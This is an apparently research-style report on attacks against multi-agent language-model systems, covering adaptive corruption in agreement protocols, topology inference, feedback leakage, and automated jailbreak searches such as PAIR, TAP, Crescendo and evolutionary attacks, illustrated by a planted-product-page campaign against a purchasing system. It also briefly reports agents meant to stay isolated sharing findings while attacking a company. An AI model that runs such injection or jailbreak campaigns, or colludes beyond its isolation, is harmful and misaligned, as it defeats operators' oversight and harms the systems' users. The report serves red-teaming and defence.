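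Efron's proof shows how the attacker causes the delay. Once all the members' coin tosses are fixed, the protocol is deterministic, and a classical argument shows that an attacker can delay it for R rounds by crashing at most one member per round. There are at most n^O(R) such crash schedules, so one of them causes this delay for at least a fraction p = n^−O(R) of all possible coin tosses. An attacker who watches the tosses as they happen can force any event of probability p by corrupting about √(n log(1/p)) members. Setting this number equal to t and solving for R gives R ≈ t²/(n log n), up to constant factors.

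The attacker in these results reads every message and every member's internal state, sees the current round's random choices before it acts, and has unlimited computing power. To cause the slowdown, it needs both this view and the freedom to wait before choosing its victims. The static attacker in the O(log n) result has the same view, so the view alone isn't enough. The freedom to wait isn't enough either. Efron notes that under adaptive corruption, agreement takes a roughly constant expected number of rounds if the members have private channels, or if the attacker has limited computing power and cannot see internal states.

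### Tossing a coin together

Fast agreement protocols rely on a common coin, a random bit that all members share and use to settle deadlocks. In the simplest version, every member announces +1 or −1 at random, and the sign of the sum is the coin's value. The sum of n tosses is typically about √n away from zero. Dufoulon and Pandurangan use this to prove that with at most ½√n corrupt members, the honest members still get a common, random result with constant probability.

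With 1,000 members, the sum of the tosses is typically about 32 away from zero. Each reversed toss moves the sum by two, so a strongly adaptive attacker can overturn such a result by corrupting 17 members on the winning side and reversing their tosses. With 100 corruptions, it can overturn almost any result that chance will produce.

Other methods work far better under static corruption, and the best withstand the corruption of nearly half the members. Most of these methods first elect a leader who tosses the coin for everyone. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this approach can't work under adaptive corruption, because the attacker waits for the election and then corrupts the winner.

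Ben-Or and Linial conjectured in 1985 that no protocol could withstand more than the order of √n adaptive corruptions. In 2015, Goldwasser and colleagues proved this, up to logarithmic factors, for single-round protocols under strongly adaptive corruption. For ordinary adaptive corruption, they also had to assume that the result doesn't depend on who sent which message. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz removed that assumption in 2018 for protocols in which each member speaks once. Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved the limit for protocols of any length in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020). For 1,000 members, the tolerable number of corruptions therefore falls from nearly 500 to about 30, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

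In some protocols, the attacker can force one result but not the other. Haitner and Karidi-Heller describe a protocol in which each member announces 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, and the result is 1 only if everybody announces 1. A single corrupt member can force a 0, but even n/2 corrupt members can't raise the chance of a 1 above about 61%. A company that only has to prevent one kind of error, such as approving a bad offer, can therefore require unanimous approval, though any corrupt checker can then block an order.

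### When the attacker can delete messages

Members have to send more messages when the attacker can delete them. Abraham and colleagues prove that under strongly adaptive corruption, a protocol that succeeds with probability ¾ + ε needs at least (εt)² messages on average. If honest members send fewer, some member receives messages from only a few others. The attacker can corrupt those few as they send their messages and delete the ones meant for that member, who then receives nothing and has to guess the result.

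The bound is about seven billion messages for a protocol that never fails and has a million members, a third of them corrupt. It has no practical effect on a dozen agents that all message each other anyway, but it rules out saving messages in a large system by letting a small committee act for everyone. If the attacker can't delete messages, however, Abraham and colleagues show that such savings are possible even under adaptive corruption, using standard cryptography and a registry of public keys.

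### Hiding the committee and replacing it

The marketplace was vulnerable because it announced the list of checkers before the vote. *Algorand* (Chen and Micali, 2016), a design for a public payment ledger, has members select themselves in secret. Each member runs a lottery on its own machine, using a cryptographic function that nobody else can evaluate for it. A winner gets a credential that anyone can check, but shows it only when it sends its message. By then, corrupting the winner is too late to change that message. An attacker who has to corrupt checkers before they reveal themselves must again guess who they are, with odds of about 3 in 100,000.

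A single vote needs only one message per checker, but agreement takes several rounds, and after the first round the attacker knows who is on the committee. Chen and Micali therefore designed an agreement protocol that secretly draws a new committee for every step. *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) describes this as player replaceability, because security doesn't depend on any particular member staying honest. The committees must have more than 15 members, though, because this kind of agreement needs more than two thirds of a committee to be honest. Five corrupt members out of 15 are enough to break it, and if a tenth of all members are corrupt, about 1.3% of draws include at least five.

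Corrupting a checker after it has voted can still be useful, because the attacker gets its key and can sign a second, contradictory vote. *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries* (Dryja, Liu and Narula, 2020) compares the known remedies. In Algorand, members use short-lived keys and erase them before sending, but secure erasure is hard to ensure in real software. Another remedy makes the lottery depend on the vote, so a checker drawn to vote for one offer would have only a 1.5% chance of being eligible to vote for another.

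This second remedy works for yes-or-no decisions, but an attacker can exploit it when there are many possible values. Every slightly different offer produces a new draw, so an attacker with 100 corrupt checkers can generate offers until one gives it a majority. At odds of 3 in 100,000, it would need about 30,000 to 40,000 tries, which takes a computer very little time. Dryja and colleagues call this vote grinding. Their protocol makes members complete a slow computation for each vote, which additional processors can't speed up.

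A mobile adversary requires a different defense. Suppose five servers hold shares of the coordinator's signing key, and any three shares are enough to reconstruct it. An attacker who breaks into a different server each month and keeps the shares has the key in the third month. The servers can prevent this by renewing their shares without changing the key. In the usual scheme, the key is the value f(0) of a random polynomial f, and each server holds the value of f at another point. The servers jointly generate a random polynomial z with z(0) = 0 and add its values to their shares. The new polynomial f + z still gives the key at 0, but old and new shares cannot be combined to reconstruct it. As *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) explains, the attacker must now corrupt three servers between one renewal and the next. *Pivot* (2026), which uses the same technique,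 requires honest servers to erase their old shares, since a later break-in would otherwise recover them.

### What carries over to language-model agents

The lesson about the order of events applies to any system that assigns roles. If a dishonest supplier learns which checker will review its offer, it can write its page for that checker. Drawing the checker after the offer is final, and keeping the draw secret until the verdict, prevents this and adds almost no overhead. But it helps little if another member is a permanent target, such as the coordinator in the purchasing system. Every decision passes through the coordinator, so an attacker doesn't need to wait for a draw. Designs meant to withstand corrupt agents can have the same weakness. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes one earlier mechanism with a fixed leader and another with a rotating one.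 Rotation helps little against adaptive corruption if everyone knows which agent will lead next.

The proofs carry over less well to multi-agent systems, because they limit the attacker to t corruptions on the assumption that it must take over each member separately. If all 15 checkers run the same model, a product page that fools one will probably fool several. Choosing the checkers secretly doesn't help against a text that every possible checker would read and believe.

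Chu argues that the classical guarantees don't apply to language-model agents at all, because their outputs vary, their reasoning is opaque, and the number of compromised agents can grow as an infection spreads. Chu is right about the growth, but the objection about variation seems too strong, since many agreement protocols use randomness and tolerate any behavior from corrupt members. The difficulty is that the proofs assume honest members follow the protocol exactly.

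An honest agent can make a mistake or be talked out of the right answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) handles mistakes by counting unreliable agents as corrupt, along with hostile ones. The theory still holds, but the protocol can then tolerate fewer attackers. If a group of four checkers can tolerate one corrupt member, a single confused checker means it can't also tolerate an attacker. Persuasion is harder to handle this way, because every message from a corrupt member may corrupt another agent.

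### Experiments with language-model agents

Agents can fail to agree through mistakes alone. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer one number over another. The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. With no attacker present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The success rate was 67.4% for the larger model and 15.8% for the smaller one, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Merely mentioning in the prompt that some agents might be malicious lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

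Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones. The groups succeeded far less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and they seldom settled on an invalid result. The stopping rule may explain some of the timeouts, since it required two thirds of all agents to vote to stop. With four hostile agents among twelve, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop, so one hesitant agent was enough to cause a timeout. In a purchasing system, this kind of failure would delay an order of chairs rather than let an attacker steal money.

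A simple rule from classical theory can prevent much of the damage. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running on the small model Llama-3.2-3B. In theory, the agents can reach agreement with up to seven hostile agents added, but they often failed with fewer. Anand and Pappas then filtered the proposals each honest agent received, removing the B highest and B lowest, where B is the number of hostile agents. Success rose to about 100%. In one set of ten runs per condition, with two hostile agents, it rose from 10% to 100%. The filter also raised success from 60% to 100% when there was no attacker, so it must correct some of the honest agents' own failures to converge.

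The near-perfect score is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because the attacker was not defence-aware. The hostile agents were not told about the filter and were instructed to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes. That is why the filter kept working beyond the point where theory gives any guarantee. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker proposing numbers within the honest range could evade it.

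The evidence on persuasion is more reassuring so far. *MADBench* (2026) tests debates in which agents propose answers, discuss them and then decide. When three of five agents were compromised and gave the same wrong answer, the attack succeeded 28.30% of the time. But at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so the attackers seem to have won mainly by outvoting the others. The paper adds that more carefully designed arguments might persuade more agents. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) uses a set-up that would show this more directly, because only the benign agents submit a final answer after three rounds of discussion, so an insider can affect the result only through what it says.

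Most of these tests use static corruption, even where the hostile agents adapt what they say. Berdoz and colleagues assign the hostile roles at the start, as do Anand and Pappas. The attacker in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) holds one fixed place in the debate and argues for a wrong answer prepared in advance. In the debate test of *The Consensus Trap* (2026), the same agents are corrupt in both rounds. An attacker that could read the first round before choosing its victims might take over the agent whose argument the others found most convincing, or the one whose vote would tip the majority. Running the same debate with the same number of corrupt agents, chosen before the start in one version and after the first round in the other, would measure how much choosing later helps the attacker.

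## What an attacker learns from each attempt

The strongest attackers in the theory of agreement protocols read every message before they act. A dishonest supplier reads almost none, but it can learn a little each time an offer fails. The more it learns from each failure, the fewer failures it needs before an offer succeeds.

It helps to think of feedback as a channel that carries information from the system to the attacker. Let X be whatever the attacker doesn't know, such as which version of a page would work, and let Y be what it observes after an attempt. The content of the channel is the average reduction in the attacker's uncertainty,

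I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H is the entropy, measured in bits. An attacker that faces n equally likely possibilities has log₂ n bits of uncertainty.

### What the purchasing system gives away

The information an attacker gets through this channel depends on the attacker's position. The table compares a supplier outside the system, a compromised checker, and a dishonest employee who makes the purchase requests.

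| Signal | Dishonest supplier | Compromised checker | Dishonest employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | An order or nothing, days later | The coordinator's response to its verdict | The chosen offer, at once |
| Refusals | Nothing | Requests to reconsider a verdict | The wording of the refusal |
| Tool errors | A payment that never arrives | Failed look-ups in the register | Whatever the coordinator repeats |
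| Detector scores | Nothing | Scores attached to the offers it reviews | Nothing |
| Delays | Time from page visit to order | Time from verdict to next task | Time from request to answer |
| Traces of delegation | Number and timing of visits to its page | Which offers arrive, and in what form | Progress messages, if the interface shows them |

Even when no order arrives, the supplier learns something from its own web server, which records when the reader opened the page and whether it came back. A second visit an hour later may mean that the offer reached the shortlist, which the company never chose to reveal.

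Detector scores are especially useful to an attacker because they can change from one failed attempt to the next. If a rewrite lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, the attacker knows the change helped, even though the detector blocked both versions.

### Four choices with five options each

Suppose an offer must get past four agents in turn, and the supplier has five versions of its text for each agent. Exactly one version works on each agent, so one of 5⁴ = 625 combinations succeeds. If the supplier learns only whether an order came, it has to try the combinations one by one, which takes (625 + 1)/2 = 313 tries on average if it never repeats one.

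If the company sends unsuccessful suppliers an automatic notice naming the stage at which the offer failed, the supplier can keep the versions that worked and change only the one aimed at the agent that stopped the offer. Each agent can then cause at most four failures, because after four wrong versions only the right one is left. The supplier therefore fails at most 16 times, so it needs at most 17 tries, and 9 on average.

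The supplier starts with log₂ 625 ≈ 9.3 bits of uncertainty. Without the notice, its first try removes 0.017 bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no. With the notice, the first try removes 0.90 bits, about fifty times as much.

A score that only counted how many of the four versions were right, without identifying the wrong ones, would still let the supplier find the right combination by changing one version at a time and watching whether the count rose or fell. This would take at most 14 tries: one to get a starting count, up to three for each agent, and one for the finished combination.

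These figures apply to a system that always responds in the same way, but real agents behave somewhat randomly and often fail for reasons unrelated to the attack. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) tested an attack that used a planted forum post to make agents upload session data. In multi-agent systems running on GPT models, 22 of 26 failures happened because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool. An attacker that saw only the failure might have abandoned a method that worked. Repeating each attempt several times reduces this risk but makes the campaign longer.

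### Finding out who talks to whom

The supplier in the example already knew that four agents handle an offer in a fixed order. A real attacker would first have to discover this. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) defines topology inference as reconstructing a system's hidden communication links using only queries and the system's responses.

The simplest method is to ask the agents themselves. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) describes a reconnaissance phase in which the attacker uses a system's public interface to ask agents about their roles and about the agents before and after them in the workflow. A language model assembles the answers into a graph and fills obvious gaps with plausible guesses. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *WebWeaver* that basic keyword filters can easily stop such questions.

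Xiong and colleagues' own method needs one compromised agent, but the attacker never asks any agent for its identity. The attacker first trains a classifier on conversations from a system it controls, to identify which agent wrote a message from its wording. Applying the classifier to messages the compromised agent receives reveals that agent's direct contacts. To find links beyond these, the compromised agent asks its contacts to send their conversation histories and pass the request on. If they refuse, a second model estimates the missing links from the known ones. Against systems with active defences, Xiong and colleagues report that their method infers the links about 60% more accurately than earlier methods.

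The attacker needs to know which agents take part and be able to collect similar conversations. A firm that supplies one checker to a shared marketplace might manage this, but an outside supplier probably couldn't. The purchasing system's star topology would also limit what the attacker learns from a compromised checker, since it receives messages only from the coordinator. The wording of the forwarded reports might still reveal that a reader exists.

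An attacker can also exploit a small piece of this information without mapping the whole system. Malla and Siby built a system with a dispatcher, an agent that holds the user's credentials, and five specialists that can delegate tasks to each other. The attacker controls only web pages. When the shopping agent looks for product reviews, one site asks for its role, records the answer, and requires a second agent to take part. The second agent then visits another site, which uses the recorded role to ask this agent to hand a task back to the shopping agent. The shopping agent is still waiting for a reply to its first delegation, so the software can't resolve the loop and the run crashes.

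Malla and Siby ran this attack 12 times for each model and condition. The hardened condition added security instructions to the agents' role descriptions, and the reasoning condition made the agents plan before acting.

| Model | Baseline | Hardened | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

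Sonnet 4.6 gave its role to the first site in every baseline and reasoning run, although the last row suggests complete protection. Only the hardened instructions prevented this. After revealing its role, the model usually became suspicious, and it never reached the second site. A test that records only crashes would therefore count 24 runs as failed attacks, even though the attacker had learned the role, which was the goal of the first stage. Malla and Siby suspect that a subtler second stage would succeed, but they did not test one.

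The study doesn't show how much the stolen role helped the attacker, because all three conditions use it. An attacker could probably guess that a system buying products has a shopping agent. A version in which the second site uses a guessed role would measure the difference.

### Hiding the topology behind fake messages

*Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence meant to make topology inference unreliable. It adds fake links between agents and sends fake messages along them. A language model writes each fake message while the system runs, using the sender's real output and the messages the receiver already has, so that the fake message fits the task. The defence adds at most three links, choosing those that change the receiver's answers least, and checks after each addition that the system still behaves as before.

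The measure of success is edge-level F1, which combines precision, the share of guessed links that exist, with recall, the share of existing links that the attacker guessed:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

The better of two inference attacks scored over 0.87 without the defence and 0.62 with it. Three fake links used about 1,000 extra tokens. The system's outputs stayed statistically equivalent in all 18 combinations of model, topology and task set, and in 16 of them the tests also ruled out an accuracy loss of more than five percentage points.

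Cheung and colleagues also tested an attacker that knows fake messages may be present and removes suspicious ones before inferring the topology. One filter used a language model to pick out the fakes. The other removed the messages least similar to the task, and was even given the number of fakes. Both removed so many genuine messages that the attack got worse, with F1 falling to about 0.50.

A defence can lower an attacker's F1 without hiding any real links. Suppose a system has five real links and the defence adds three false ones. An attacker that lists all eight has a recall of 1 and a precision of 5/8, which gives an F1 of 0.77. That list may be good enough if the attacker only wants to know which agent is worth attacking.

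The filtering attacker is defence-aware, but it does not learn from its attempts. It reads a finished transcript and applies one of two fixed filters. An attacker that could change a message and watch how the receiver responded could better distinguish fake messages from real ones, because the defence deliberately chooses fake messages that hardly affect the receiver. Cheung and colleagues name stronger adaptive attackers as future work.

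The defence also assumes that the attacker has already obtained the messages between agents, for example from leaked memory. Regardless of what such an attacker concludes about the topology, it may know prices, account numbers and the checker's reasoning. According to Cheung and colleagues, the method in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* instead reshapes the messages to suggest a false topology and relies on the attacker never seeing the originals.

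### What each side remembers

An attacker benefits from feedback only if it keeps a record of it. A supplier that picked one of the 625 combinations at random each time, without recording earlier tries, would need 625 tries on average. If it remembered which combinations had failed, it would need 313 on average, and if it also remembered the stage notices, it would need 9. The supplier keeps these records itself, so the company can't erase them.

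In the battles run by Jain and colleagues, attackers with access to their history did far better than those without it, but the defender usually had no such record. They therefore tested defenders that had a record too. Opus 4.6 attacked three defenders in three scenarios, with two sets of instructions. One set described each attempt as a new session, and the other described it as a continuation of the same dialogue.

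| Attacker's instructions | Defender without memory | Defender with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Written for new sessions | 31 of 54 (57.4%) | 17 of 54 (31.5%) |
| Written for a continuing dialogue | 2 of 54 (3.7%) | 8 of 54 (14.8%) |

With the attacker's instructions unchanged, giving the defender memory cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 57.4% to 31.5%. Tailoring the instructions to a continuing dialogue lowered it further, to 14.8%. Memory can't explain this second drop, because the tailored instructions did even worse against a defender without memory. They seem to have made the attacker weaker, even when they described the defender correctly.

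The benefit of memory came almost entirely from one scenario, in which the defender turns meeting notes into tasks and must keep an account number out of the tasks. Memory cut successful attacks in that scenario from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In a scenario about protecting a password they fell only from 13 to 11, and in one about accepting a research paper they stayed at 5. Perhaps a defender that has just read several versions of the same planted request recognises the next one, but can still reveal a password in a single careless answer.

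*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that keeps a summary of only the security-relevant facts, separate from the agent's own memory. After each step, one component updates the summary using the previous version and the latest interaction. Before the agent acts, a judge compares the proposed action with the summary and can block it. This should catch attacks whose individual steps look harmless.

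The defence reduced the ASR from 100% to 8.3% against a malicious user who chains such steps together, and to zero against injections that persist over many steps. The attacker could see the agent's actions and revise its approach, but had no access to the defence. The results therefore don't show how well the memory would hold up against an attacker that knows the judge's criteria. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's behaviour can influence the memory indirectly.

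The memory also covers only one run, but the purchasing company faces campaigns that may last months. To learn from them, the company would have to recognise that several failed offers came from the same attacker, who can register a new firm for each offer. It would also have to notice the attacks. In Malla and Siby's loop attack, the GPT-5.4 system resisted half of the attempts but did not warn the user about any of them.

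### Whether hiding feedback protects the system

Hiding the stage notices doesn't stop the supplier in the four-choice example, because one of the 625 combinations still works. But it slows the supplier down, which can amount to protection if attempts are scarce. At one purchase request a week, the 313 tries needed on average without notices take six years, while the 17 that always suffice with notices take four months. The difference grows quickly with the number of choices. With ten choices, a blind search needs almost five million tries on average, while 41 always suffice if each failure reveals the first wrong choice.

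This protection disappears if the attacker can get the same information elsewhere, for instance by practising on a copy of the system. Carlini and colleagues require that a defender's secret be easy to replace and that queries not reveal it. A topology does poorly on both conditions, and replacing it after a leak would require the company to reorganise its workflow. Role names are easier to replace, and the company could randomise them for every run, but that wouldn't stop the loop attack because both sites act within the same run.

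Secrecy also causes problems for honest suppliers, who want to know why they lost an order, and for the company's staff, who need error messages to repair faults. A reasonable compromise is to keep the details in an internal log and send every unsuccessful supplier the same reply after the same delay. The company should not take the resulting low ASR as evidence that its agents resist manipulation. It can check how much the agents depend on secrecy by running the same attacker twice, once with only the supplier's view and once with the full log.

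Limiting each supplier's attempts helps less if attackers share what they find. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes how agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated shared their findings while attacking the AI company Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. In the purchasing example, five suppliers that shared their stage notices could try all five versions for one agent at once and would need only four purchase requests. Even without the notices, ten suppliers that divided the 625 combinations among themselves would need about seven months on average instead of six years.

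## Simulating an adaptive attacker with a language model that searches

Feedback from failed attempts helps an attacker only if it can use that feedback to improve the next one. People do this well, but they are slow and expensive, so many tests use a language model instead. The model writes an attack, reads what happened, and writes another.

### The loop

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps: propose, score, select and update. When a language model does the searching, the loop needs a goal, access to the target, an attacker model, a scorer and a budget of B attempts. It may also start from a few known attacks. Between rounds it keeps a memory M of earlier attempts. Each round goes as follows:

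1. Propose: the attacker model reads the goal and some of M, and writes one or more candidates a₁, …, a_b.
2. Score: the test program runs each candidate aᵢ against the target and records an observation yᵢ. The scorer turns the result into a number sᵢ.
3. Select: the program picks the candidates worth building on.
4. Update: the program adds each (aᵢ, yᵢ, sᵢ) to M and decides which entries the attacker model will read next.

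The loop stops when a candidate succeeds or the attempts run out. The attacker model's weights stay the same throughout, so everything it learns about the target is in M. (Some attackers also train their weights, which takes far more attempts.)

The observation yᵢ should contain only what the simulated attacker could see. In a test of a dishonest supplier, for example, yᵢ would leave out the messages between agents. But if the scorer reads the company's full log and the attacker model then sees the score, the attacker learns something from the log that no supplier would know.

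### One line of refinement, or a tree

Early versions of this loop were built to jailbreak a single model. To use them for prompt injection, a tester places each candidate in a web page or document that the agent reads.

The simplest search method is PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues presented in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). The attacker model writes one candidate at a time, and the target sees only that candidate. After a failure, the program adds the candidate, the target's reply and the score to a history, and the attacker model reads the full history before trying again. It must also write down how well its latest attempt did, which encourages it to reason about the failure.

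A single line of attempts can get stuck on a poor first idea. Chao and colleagues therefore ran 30 separate lines of at most three attempts each, for a maximum of 90 queries. This worked for 48% of harmful requests to GPT-4, with about 24 queries per success, but for only 4% of requests to Llama-2 and none to Claude 2. Much of PAIR's success probably comes from starting 30 times, because only the second and third attempts in each line can benefit from feedback. Jain and colleagues instead use one line of up to 15 attempts in their 2026 battles.

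*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of each surviving candidate prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards variations that no longer ask for what the attacker wants, and the program sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores the replies from 1 to 10, and the program keeps the ten best candidates for the next round, up to a limit of ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and no discarding.

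Mehrotra and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target and 50 harmful requests. The full method succeeded 84% of the time and used 22.5 queries on average. Without the check for off-topic candidates, it succeeded 72% of the time and used 55.4 queries. With only one variation per round, it succeeded 48% of the time and used 33.1 queries, even though they restarted the search up to 40 times. Extra restarts therefore didn't make up for being unable to compare variations and continue from the best one.

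Discarding candidates before sending them is especially useful to an attacker with few attempts. A supplier could have a language model write a hundred pages, reject ninety-nine and publish one. The purchasing company would see only the published page, and only that page would count as an attempt.

Researchers still use TAP as a test. He et al. (2026) give it 250 attempts for each pair of user task and injected task. Nasr et al. warn against relying on such general-purpose searches with a small budget, because nobody has adapted them to the defence. In this report's terms, TAP is adaptive, but it isn't defence-aware unless the tester tells the attacker model how the defence works.

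The attacker model also matters. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-4B, which has only four billion parameters, wrote the attacks for both TAP and an evolutionary search. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its largest reasoning budget. A defence that withstands attacks from the small model may fail against the large one, even with the same search algorithm and number of attempts.

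### Escalating within one conversation

PAIR and TAP start a new conversation with the target for each attempt, so the target never sees the attacker's earlier failures. Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, works within a single conversation. The attacker opens with a harmless question related to its goal, then asks for a little more each time, referring back to the target's replies. No single message needs to look malicious, so the attack is hard for an input filter to catch.

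If the target refuses, the attacker removes the refused message from the conversation and tries a different one. This step, called backtracking, keeps the agreement built up so far and hides the refusal from the target. Russinovich and colleagues also automated the method, and their program is part of PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red-teaming.

A fixed list of messages is a poor substitute for this attack, because the attacker bases each message on the previous reply. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) shows how much a single-message test can miss. The jailbreak defence Circuit Breakers had reduced the average ASR of unseen single-message attacks to 3.8%. When the researchers ran PyRIT's Crescendo with up to ten turns and ten backtracks, the scorer counted 54.2% of attacks as successful. The scorer's judgments didn't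 always match the researchers' definition of success, so the exact figure is uncertain. *PsychoPass* (2026) also uses PyRIT's Crescendo, with up to eight turns and two backtracks.

In the purchasing system, a dishonest supplier can't easily use Crescendo if the reader opens each page without remembering the last. A dishonest employee could try it on the coordinator. Backtracking requires an interface that lets the employee edit or delete earlier messages, and the company can choose not to offer one. The employee would then have to continue with the refusal still in the conversation, or start a new one and lose the agreement built up so far.

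### A population of attacks

Evolutionary search keeps many different attacks at once. The version Nasr and colleagues used has three parts: a controller that stores past attacks and picks some to improve, a language model that rewrites them, and a scorer. They call the language model a mutator, though its changes, unlike biological mutations, aren't random. It writes new candidates based on the chosen attacks, the target's responses, and a critic model's scores from 1 to 10.

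If the controller kept only the highest-scoring attacks, the collection could soon fill with near copies of one idea. Nasr and colleagues avoid this with MAP-Elites. The controller sorts attacks into a grid by length and by how much they differ from others, and keeps only the best attack in each cell. A long attack with a mediocre score can therefore survive if it is the best in its cell. The controller also keeps several separate collections and shows the mutator some randomly chosen attacks alongside the best ones.

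Nasr et al. doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much. They tried a simpler version with one collection, but MAP-Elites did better in a few settings, so they used it for the rest without tuning it. He et al. run a similar search for 31 generations of eight candidates, almost the same number of attempts as in their TAP test.

| Method | What it keeps | How feedback guides the search | Example of a budget |
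|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | One history per line | The attacker model reads all earlier failures in the line | 30 lines of 3 attempts (Chao and colleagues) |
| TAP | A tree of candidates | Scores also determine which branches continue | 250 attempts (He and colleagues) |
| Crescendo | One conversation | Each message builds on the last reply, and refusals lead to backtracking | 8 turns, 2 backtracks (*PsychoPass*) |
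| Evolutionary search | A varied population | Scores determine which attacks survive and which the mutator sees | 800 attempts (Nasr and colleagues) |

### A campaign against the purchasing system

Suppose the purchasing company tests a copy of its system. The simulated attacker is an approved supplier that wants an order for its overpriced chairs and controls only its own product page. The attacker model writes four versions of the page per round. The scorer reads the full log and gives 0 if the planted text has no effect on the reader's report, 3 if the report repeats it, 5 if the checker passes the offer, 7 if the coordinator shortlists it, and 10 if the company places an order.

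| Round | What the attacker tried | What it observed | What it changed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four pages with different approaches | Three scored 0. The reader repeated a claim from the fourth, but the checker rejected the offer (3) | Built on the fourth page |
| 2 | The same approach with four different claims | The checker rejected three claims that contradicted its register and passed one it couldn't check (5) | Dropped every claim the checker could look up |
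| 3 | Four other claims that the checker couldn't verify | Two offers reached the shortlist (7), but the coordinator chose a cheaper supplier | Kept both pages and aimed the text at the price comparison |
| 4 | Two variations of each page | The third one won the order (10) | Stopped after 15 attempts |

Apart from the final success, the company also learns from the record that the checker passes claims it cannot verify and that the coordinator gives those claims weight. The company could have the checker mark such claims as unverified, then start a new campaign against the changed system. It could also replay the winning page several times to see whether the page works reliably or succeeded by chance.

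An attacker model with only the supplier's view could not tell the 14 failures apart, so it would have no basis for choosing the fourth page of round one over the other three.

### How much one attacker model finds

A search can only try attacks that its attacker model generates. To examine this limit, Jain and colleagues pooled the results of their three attackers, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counted the distinct inputs that succeeded against each defender.

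| Defender | Best single attacker | All three attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 |

Pooling gave 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best single attacker, but it also took three times as many battles. The comparison is weak evidence that the attackers found different weaknesses. Two inputs count as distinct unless they are identical, and language models rarely write the same message twice. Each pooled figure is the sum of the three attackers' own counts, so pooling removed no duplicates. The best attacker might have produced more distinct successful inputs than the pool if it had fought all the battles.

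At least one attacker succeeded in 28 of the 63 combinations of scenario and defender (21 scenarios, three defenders). Opus succeeded in 24, Gemini in 12 and GPT-5.4 in 5. Adding the other two attackers to Opus therefore uncovered only four more vulnerable combinations, while a tester who relied on GPT-5.4 alone would have missed 23 of the 28.

A weak attacker can win where a strong one fails, but with five battles per combination, a lack of wins is weak evidence that an attacker model has a blind spot. In a scenario where a merchant in a game has to resist false claims of authority, GPT-5.4 won 8 of 15 battles and Opus won none. In a later experiment, Opus won 10 of 15 battles against Gemini in the same scenario, after losing all five in the first. Opus was evidently capable of the attack, and something about the set-up may have changed between the experiments.

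### Refusals, stalled searches and flawed scorers

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack can look harmful. Jain and colleagues say their attackers' refusals limit what the benchmark can discover. A refused attempt uses part of the budget without testing the target, so a low ASR may partly reflect the attacker's safety training. Testers can guard against this by reporting how often the attacker refused and using a more compliant model for some campaigns.

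A search can also stall when every attempt fails and all the failures score the same. TAP, for example, keeps the highest-scoring candidates and breaks ties arbitrarily, so if every failure scored zero, it would choose which ones to keep at random. Nasr and colleagues found that a score recording only success or failure reduced their evolutionary search to little more than random search. The probabilities a model assigns to its output didn't help either, so they used the target's responses and the critic's scores. Even so, the search usually made little progress after 100 to 200 queries. They suspect extra queries would help more if the search ran several lines in parallel.

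Better feedback makes the search depend more on the scorer, which can count failed attacks as successes or miss real successes. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic scorers with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 cases. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often (88%), but it counted 16% of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, did so for only 7%, but missed 47% of the real successes. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they considered false successes the worse error. In a search, though, a missed success also gives the attacker model false feedback, and it may abandon an attack that works.

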